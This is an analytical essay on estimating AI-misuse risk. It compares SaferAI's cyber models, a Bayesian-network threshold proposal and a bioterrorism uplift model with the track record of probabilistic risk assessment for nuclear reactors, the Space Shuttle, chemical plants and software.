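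SaferAI compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The humans' final estimate of how much AI increases the damage was much larger, in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The invented example at the start shows how this can happen. If the simulated experts give half the human figure for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack, their total is one-eighth of the human total, even if both groups give the same chance of success. Close agreement on the probabilities is therefore not very reassuring. Nobody knows whether the humans or the simulations were nearer the truth, but eight of the nine models depend on a method that gave much lower answers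 the one time SaferAI could compare it with people. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, as one would expect when a single AI system simulates all five.

### Combining the estimates

By the sixth step, each factor is a range instead of a single number. SaferAI combines the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor, with more likely values picked more often, multiplies the values together and records the result. Multiplying only the best guesses would ignore the ranges, and multiplying all the lowest values would give a total that is almost certainly too low.

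In the invented example, the first draw might be 150 groups, an 8% chance of trying and a 1% chance of success, which gives 0.12 attacks a year. The second might be 320 groups, 5% and 4%, giving 0.64, and the third 100 groups, 3% and 2%, giving 0.06. After 100,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results to find the median and the 95th percentile, which only 5% of the results exceed. SaferAI takes all the values in a given draw from the same expert, so that it doesn't combine one person's view of the gangs with another's view of the damage.

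Monte Carlo simulation works out what the experts' ranges imply when combined, which few people can do in their heads, but it adds no new evidence. The spread of the results reflects only the experts' doubts about the inputs. If the model omits an important route to harm, or if all nine experts are too optimistic, running more draws won't correct the error. The simulation also treats some quantities as unrelated that probably aren't. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, and that their method doesn't capture this.

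### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. AI that could do every task in both benchmarks raised it further. The biggest increase from the 2025 systems was in the amateur's invoice fraud, where AI helps write convincing emails. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

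In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI apparently reduced the expected damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

To see how, take a factor with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a standard formula in which the average is

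(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6,

so the average is 13.5. Now suppose a simulated expert leaves the most likely value at 10 but gives a narrow range of 8 to 12. The average drops to 10. The expert hasn't said that AI makes attackers any worse, but the expected damage has fallen by a quarter, and the same thing can happen in several factors at once.

SaferAI recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but suggests they can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. That seems a little generous for the eight scenarios without human experts, because a quirk in how the simulations represent uncertainty can help turn an increase into a decrease.

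The models' known simplifications bias the estimates in both directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The models assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI and that defenders don't adapt, both of which make the damage look larger. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and probably give too little weight to rare, enormous losses, which makes the damage look smaller.

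The best thing about the models is that evidence could show they are wrong, which would be much harder with a rating of "moderate". One model predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. If AI systems reach that level and the rise doesn't come, SaferAI will have to revise the model.

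### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to use similar tools to decide where to set limits for AI. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain that companies' cyber thresholds typically aren't based on specific accounts of how an attack would unfold. They think thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when an AI system is getting close to one, and propose using Bayesian networks to set them.

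A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and each arrow means that one thing directly influences another. Each box has probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. For example, one box might be "AI gives fraudsters real help", with a probability of 20%. An arrow leads from it to a second box, "reports of fraud jump this year", with a probability of 80% if AI helps and 30% if it doesn't. Out of 100 situations, AI would be helping in 20, and reports would jump in 16 of those. Reports would also jump in 24 of the 80 situations where AI isn't helping. So AI is helping in 16 of the 40 situations with a jump, and seeing a jump raises the probability that AI is helping from 20% to 40%.

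A network can also handle causes shared by several stages, which simply multiplying the average chances ignores. Imagine an attack with five stages. Half the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the skilled half get through all five stages 59% of the time, so the true figure for the whole group is about 30%. A network with a box for skill and arrows from it to every stage gives the right answer. SaferAI more simply asks experts for the chance of passing each stage *given* that the attacker passed the one before. In this example, the right answer for the second stage would be 82%, because most attackers who get that far are skilled. This method works only if the experts remember to make the adjustment.

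SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but fairly limited ones in which a user enters test scores and gets damage in dollars. Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence and updating the estimate as more arrives. They use AI-assisted phishing to show how to turn a general worry into measurable variables. They deliberately don't propose a definitive threshold, so an official can't take a limit from their work. Somebody also has to fill in all the probabilities, and where there are no data, those will be expert judgements like SaferAI's.

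### A much shorter model

Luca Righetti built a simpler model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. The model estimates what a company's test results imply about the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. It draws on historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events.

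The central input is an assumption about uplift. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points (for example, from 2% to 12%), and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion.

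A reader can work out some of the model's other assumptions from these outputs. Dividing the 12,000 expected deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance gives about 1.4 million, so the average epidemic in the model must kill roughly that many people. Dividing $100 billion by 12,000 gives a value of about $8 million per life. An official who thinks an attack by one person would more likely kill 100,000 can scale the result down to about 850 expected deaths a year without changing the rest of the model.

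The 1.0% applies only if AI provides the assumed uplift, and GovAI notes that safeguards could lower the risk significantly, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as a forecast of the risk from today's AI. The expected damage is higher in scenarios where AI or other tools also help to discover new viruses.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, although everyone was very uncertain. This agreement gives the result some support, but the support would be stronger if the reviewers had made their estimates before seeing the report, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just read. SaferAI raises the same worry about the experts who checked its baselines.

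The biosecurity specialists expected about a fivefold increase, fairly close to Righetti's sevenfold, although their estimates also covered epidemics started by states or organised groups and assumed different AI abilities. Both sets of estimates depend heavily on judgements about what a person with a capable AI system could do in a laboratory, so an official who doubts those judgements should doubt both figures.

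## What happened when nuclear, space and chemical regulators relied on calculated probabilities?

Engineers were calculating the risk of nuclear accidents decades before anyone tried to calculate the risk from AI, and reactors have now run long enough to check some of the estimates. The engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they break an accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. The more recent risk models for AI misuse use a similar method, so PRA's record in older industries is useful evidence of how accurate such estimates are.

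### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. In an invented reactor with two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, cooling fails only if both pumps fail. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one time in 10,000. Where any one of several causes could produce the failure alone, the engineer adds their probabilities instead, which is accurate enough when they are small.

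An event tree starts with a mishap and traces what could follow. Suppose a cooling pipe in the same reactor leaks once every 100 years. At the first branch, the pumps either start or fail, and the fault tree gives a 0.0001 probability that they fail. The core is therefore damaged once in a million years (0.01 × 0.0001). At the second branch, the containment building either holds or lets radioactivity out. If it lets radioactivity out one time in ten, that happens once in ten million years.

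These figures are only right if the pumps fail independently. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two pumps that both break down because workers maintained both incorrectly. Suppose one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a mistake like that. The shared mistake alone disables both pumps one time in 1,000. Adding the unrelated failures gives

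0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

which is about eleven times the original answer. Neither pump has become any less reliable, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Buying a third pump wouldn't solve it either. On paper, a third pump cuts the chance of losing all cooling from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If the same crew maintains it in the same way, the true figure stays at about one in 1,000.

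In March 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve together would be roughly one in 100 billion. The calculation deliberately ignores shared causes of failure, which engineers had known about since at least the 1960s. But it is hard to identify all the shared causes and estimate the probability of each.

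### The Reactor Safety Study

The first attempts to calculate the chance of a nuclear disaster went badly. General Electric tried in 1953 for its plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, but concluded after eight months that it couldn't get realistic answers, partly because its statisticians didn't understand the reactors and its engineers didn't understand the statistics. Raju recounts that in 1966 the company put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years, and multiplied those chances together as if the failures were independent. A contractor working for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, produced figures as low as one in ten million billion a year. Bartel points out that at that rate a reactor could run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before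 a major accident. The commission didn't publish the report.

When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it, the commission promised a new study instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, the NRC had replaced the old commission as regulator. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance each year of a core melt somewhere in the country.

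Most people learned of these results from the executive summary, which made a much more memorable comparison. It said the 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in an American population centre.

The comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A table a few paragraphs later in the summary covered illnesses that would develop more slowly. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which probably means several thousand in all. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident rises to one in 10,000 per year, so an accident causing thousands of cancers was about a hundred times more likely than the meteor. An official could have worked this out from the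 summary, without access to the study's data.

The summary also claimed that the true probabilities were within a factor of about five of its figures. Congressman Morris Udall complained that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much.

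The review chaired by Harold Lewis found that Rasmussen's team had made errors in both directions. The team had dealt inadequately with shared causes, which made accidents look too rare. It had also made accidents look too common by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Much of the data was thin, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. Lewis and colleagues also called the report "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from start to finish. They thought this had severely hampered the outside review that might have caught the other problems. Interviewed for *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct without there being any way to measure whether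 they were.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research body, disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the results could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and were more likely too pessimistic.

The NRC sided with its reviewers. In 1975 its chairman had called the study "soundly based and impressive". In January 1979 a later chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement on the study. The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). From then on, staff could send out copies of the study only with the critical review attached.

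The same statement supported wider use of PRA. The NRC told its staff that they could use the technique to compare accident sequences or designs. They could state the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or show that their estimate was conservative. Lewis and colleagues had recommended much the same. Six of the seven thought the method sound, but Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had so far established.

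Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who had misread their instruments switched off pumps the core needed. Rasmussen's team had not identified that sequence, but it had warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than people thought. Most safety work at the time concentrated on huge pipe breaks, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC wasn't giving the team's warning enough weight. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, as the study had predicted. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said about 40 years later that the study's accident frequencies had turned out "more or less right".

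### Calculated and observed accident rates

Budnitz's judgement can be compared with the accident record. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) that the world's commercial reactors had run by the end of 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. The other three were the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, all part of the same disaster. The NRC's 2016 guide to PRA lists several other ways to count.

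| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at commercial reactors worldwide | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| A longer worldwide list that includes experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Only Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Core damage at US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

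Nobody seriously disputes that these accidents happened, but the accident rate varies threefold depending on what counts as an accident and which reactors are counted.

The NRC also collected fairly recent PRA results for 61 American reactors. The median was about one in 20,000 a year, coincidentally the same figure as in WASH-1400. Raju's worldwide rate is about ten times higher than this median. The American rate is about five times higher, slightly more than the power companies' institute had thought possible, but it rests on one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. From that record, the NRC calculates that the true American rate probably lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,250. One in 20,000 is well within that range, so the American record can't show that the calculation was wrong.

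The companies selling new reactors have claimed far lower figures. Areva put the chance of core damage in its EPR design at one in 1.4 million a year, and Westinghouse put it at one in two million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave one in ten million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju argues that the accident record rules such figures out. Eight core-damage accidents had occurred by 2012. If the true rate had always been one in ten million a year, the chance of even one by then would have been roughly one in 650.

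The NRC objects to such comparisons because they treat all reactors as identical. American plants alone differ more than tenfold in calculated risk, and operators have made many changes since the early accidents. Raju replies that the conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially over time or differed greatly between regions.

A cruder test gives a similar answer. It excludes Chernobyl, Greifswald and both French accidents, on the grounds that those reactors were unlike American ones, but keeps all 15,247 reactor-years. This favors the industry, because many of those years belong to the excluded designs. The rate is still one accident in 3,800 reactor-years, or one in 7,600 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Both rates are well above one in 20,000, though with so few accidents, the gap for the lower rate could be due to chance.

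Neither argument proves that the figures for the new designs are wrong, since those designs had contributed next to nothing to the record. The EPR may be much safer than a reactor from the 1970s. But the record is a good reason to distrust PRA at such low probabilities. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC itself warned that calculated core-damage rates below one in 100,000 a year "should be viewed with caution". Areva's figure of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ is 14 times lower than that, and the Kudankulam figure is 100 times lower. The evidence could not support the last two digits of Areva's figure. The published ranges around such estimates usually reflect only uncertainty about the inputs, according to the 2016 guide, and SaferAI's ranges have the same limit.

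The inputs to these calculations have generally been more accurate than the overall risk estimates. NRC studies found that the component failure rates used in older probabilistic risk assessments broadly matched actual failure rates. Some early estimates of how often accidents would begin were too high. One would expect the inputs to be more accurate, because thousands of similar pumps and valves have run for decades, while only a handful of reactors have melted down.

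### The Space Shuttle

NASA also tried fault trees in the 1960s, but Bartel reports that it backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. The Space Shuttle flew without a full probabilistic risk assessment in its early years. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The answers in his appendix to the commission's report ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers.

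Feynman pointed out that if the chance of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA managers claimed, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But a safety officer who reviewed the records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might get a mature rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those earlier rockets had carried no people, and argued that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying people was a reason to want the Shuttle to be safe, but not evidence that it was. The managers' figure was numerology, because their argument would have produced the same number whatever the state of the rockets.

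The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights using what they had learned from three decades of flying. They put it at around 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 90 for the last flights. Even the engineers had apparently underestimated the early Shuttle's risk by a factor of ten. The recalculated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and the big improvements came after NASA had learned from the two accidents what to fix.

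The estimate of 1 in 10 may be too pessimistic. The Shuttle completed 24 flights before Challenger's last one, and if the risk were 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of that would be only 8%. But 24 safe flights weren't good evidence for 1 in 100,000 either, and testing has the same limit for any rare failure.

The errors in WASH-1400 look small compared with the error of the Shuttle's managers. Rasmussen's team had thin data and used faulty statistics, and may have been wrong by a factor of five or ten. The Shuttle's managers had no comparable analysis behind their figure. Judged by the flight record, they were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and perhaps by ten thousand for the early flights.

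### Several teams and one ammonia plant

Officials usually see one risk estimate from one team, and can't tell how much another team's estimate would have differed. Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this by having eleven teams from across Europe assess the risk from the same ammonia storage plant. (A cloud of ammonia can kill people downwind.) All the teams were competent and the plant was of an ordinary type, but the teams' risk estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, which means factors of hundreds or more.

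About a decade later, seven teams repeated the exercise on an ammonia plant in a project called ASSURANCE. This time the organisers, from the Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to find out why the answers differed, so they broke the problem into small pieces and had the teams work through the same case studies. The final report, by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues in 2002, describes large differences in the teams' estimates of how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. These differences came from each team's assumptions, data and calculation methods. Teams have to decide, for example, which failure rate to use for a pipe, how long a leak will last before somebody stops it, and how the gas will spread. Disagreements over several such choices can multiply, just as errors do in a model of AI misuse.

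The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were the most important, even though they disagreed about how often each would happen. This supports the NRC's decision in 1979 to trust PRA more for comparisons than for absolute figures. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because teams with the same training may make the same mistakes. The teams that ranked accidents by consequences alone reached completely different conclusions about which ones mattered.

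The ammonia exercises are probably the most relevant result for anyone reading an AI risk estimate. SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, even though they were filling in the same model. Teams that built their own models would presumably differ by more, and they would have far less data than the chemical engineers had.

### Why regulators kept PRA

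Despite this record, PRA is now routine in nuclear regulation. The NRC kept it mainly because looking for ways that a plant could fail turned up real dangers, whether or not the total probability was right. In WASH-1400, a valve problem was the largest single contributor to the core-melt figure for one of the two reactors, and operators of the affected reactors had dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review. Later PRAs drew attention to accidents in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to withstand such a blackout for a set period. This kind of emergency overwhelmed Fukushima in 2011.

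PRA has also led the NRC to relax rules. For instance, the agency dropped or loosened some requirements for controlling explosive gases after PRAs indicated that those requirements wouldn't help in the accidents that mattered most. A regulator that does this relies on the analysts having thought of the important accidents, so an official should be more demanding about a PRA used to justify removing a safeguard than about one used to justify adding it.

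Regulators do use the total probabilities. The NRC's goals are a calculated rate of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a rate of large radioactive releases below one in a million. But it doesn't let a plant qualify on these numbers alone. The plant must also have specific safety features and be able to cope with a list of specified accidents, however unlikely an analyst thinks they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found this mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five.

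Many decisions depend on the *change* in risk. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, an owner who wants to change how a nuclear plant operates can calculate the core-damage rate before and after. The guide treats an increase of less than one per million reactor-years as small. Suppose the owner wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs, and the calculated rate rises from 50 to 50.5 per million reactor-years. If the model missed a fault elsewhere in the plant that adds 100 per million, both totals would be badly wrong, but the difference would still be 0.5.

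The error cancels only if it is unrelated to the alteration. If the model omits a flood in which the plant would badly need that generator, the calculated change in risk is wrong too. The NRC says only that changes in risk are less sensitive to "many" of the uncertainties in PRA, which seems fair.

The other safeguard is a written standard. Regulatory Guide 1.200, first issued in 2004, sets out what a technically acceptable PRA must contain. It endorses engineering societies' standards and the industry's peer review system, in which outside specialists compare a plant's model with the standard. Nobody had been able to do this properly for WASH-1400. However, the standard leaves a gap by requiring analysts to describe their uncertainties but not to quantify them.

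The NRC also keeps its own risk models for every operating commercial reactor in the US, so it doesn't rely entirely on the plants' models. It uses its models to judge how serious an incident or inspection finding is. Its staff can therefore disagree with an owner's number and say where the disagreement comes from.

Raju observes, more cynically, that the nuclear industry doesn't appear to believe its own figures when its money is at stake. Companies that claim a core-damage rate of one in a million have fought hard over who would pay for an accident. This is some evidence that they doubt the figures, although a company that sincerely thought the chance was tiny might still reasonably fear a bill large enough to bankrupt it.

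### What AI lacks

Very little of what makes PRA workable for reactors exists for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical PRA assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They can do this reasonably well for a reactor, which has a known design and one job. A general-purpose AI system takes on almost any task its users think of, and nobody can fully explain how it reaches its decisions.

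AI systems also have no equivalent of pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with a power grid. An engineer can divide the grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but nobody knows how to divide a neural network into parts with failure rates. Developers also keep changing their systems through updates and further training, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never imagined. The paper compares this to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Touzet and colleagues think the opacity of AI systems also prevents them from yet meeting the fixed requirements that other industries combine with their probabilities.

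Deliberate harm is a further difficulty because, unlike a reactor, a criminal who is blocked by one safeguard will look for another route. Nuclear PRA offers little help with this, since the NRC notes that its published ranges typically exclude security scenarios. The attacks that SaferAI and Righetti modelled are therefore close to those that nuclear analysts tend to set aside.

AI regulators also lack the institutions that the NRC built after 1979. Judging by the published rules, they have no detailed standard for an acceptable AI risk model and no models of their own to compare with a developer's. Outsiders have begun to review developers' risk reports, but without an equivalent of Guide 1.200, they mostly have to decide for themselves what makes a report good.

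Wisakanto and colleagues, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, accept most of these difficulties and have changed the method to deal with them. In their PRA for AI framework, an assessor works through a catalogue of an AI system's features, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, rather than starting from a few well-known scenarios. The assessor traces how each feature could lead to harm, and also works backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. The assessor then gives each pathway a likelihood band, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

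Jackson and colleagues call this "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of Jackson's co-authors, so their judgment isn't independent. The record-keeping does address the complaint that WASH-1400 was inscrutable, and outsiders who can read the assumptions can at least dispute them. Bands also avoid the unwarranted precision of a figure like 7.08 × 10⁻⁷.

Assessors still need evidence to choose a band. WASH-1400 gave a range too, a factor of five either way, and its reviewers' main objection was that the evidence didn't justify so narrow a range. An assessor who has no data on how often people misuse a certain ability can't know that the frequency is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 rather than a hundred times higher. Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless want the framework to produce absolute estimates of risk, but in 1979 the NRC told its staff not to use PRA for absolute probabilities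 where the data were inadequate. The framework's results would be better supported if developers first used it as the NRC used PRA after the Lewis review, to find dangerous pathways and to compare an AI system's risk with and without a particular safeguard.

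## Can evidence support a claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely?

The companies that put their new reactors' risk of core damage at about one in a million had almost no operating record to support the figure. The most obvious evidence for such a claim is a long run of tests, flights or years in which nothing went wrong. Such a record can prove little about very rare events, and a short formula gives the limit.

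### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how high *p* could plausibly be after a clean record, set that chance at 5% and take natural logarithms:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

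By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, using the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. After 300 trials with no failures, the limit is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 1 in 20. The Shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, which gave a limit of about 12%, so that record couldn't rule out a risk of one in nine.

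To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Civil aviation has a much stricter target: less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Demonstrating that would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

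Regulators have good reason to want a target of one failure per billion hours, even though nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

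### Testing software

Software makes the problem worse because it fails through design mistakes, which can stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs exposes them. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that when a program has run for some time without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it should expect a 50% chance that it will run for as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. Someone who needs to be confident that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially have been confident before the test began.

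Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. In one military-style command and control system, testers had to run the program nearly 12 times as long to make it less than four times as reliable, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

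Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered whether redundancy could help. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers find the same problems hard and make similar mistakes. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To prove that a particular set of versions is independent enough, a tester would have to look for extremely rare joint failures, which would again take thousands of years.

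Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a program to aviation's standard would take about 16 months if the program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. Computers have also become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. The bigger doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that some readers had attributed to them. How much anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available.

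### How aviation uses the target anyway

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by leaving software faults out of the one-in-a-billion calculation. The industry's software standard set no permitted error rate, because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, developers had to follow specified practices for design, checking and documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a similar tension in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, which recommends statistical tests while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with them.

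Littlewood and Strigini summarised aviation's policy as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same results to defend the policy, arguing that regulators were right not to demand proof that nobody could supply. That defence would be stronger with good evidence that the recommended practices work, but Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that hardly anyone had collected any.

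The sociologist John Downer objects to presenting such figures as though tests and calculations had established them. He agrees that airliners are extremely safe, but he thinks the industry knows this from decades of service, in which designs changed slowly and investigators learned from each crash. A regulator who credits the calculations may expect them to work equally well for a new technology without that history.

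Britain's nuclear inspectors were more cautious. In draft guidance from 1991, they told the industry never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with a separate safeguard.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where testing can't reach, people who claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely have to rely on theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full risk has two parts:

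P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake. The report's authors could refine their calculation to one in a trillion and the total would hardly change.

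A one-in-1,000 chance that a risk assessment is seriously flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These comparisons are loose, since a team assessing a global catastrophe presumably checks its arithmetic more often than hospital staff can. But a team's model can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the test yielded 15 megatons and produced fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

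Allowing for error almost always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by far more. An estimate near the middle of the range could as easily fall as rise. Because larger estimates have more room to fall, the argument makes little difference to them. It might turn 10% into 10.001%, so it is no reason to revise the expert panel's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

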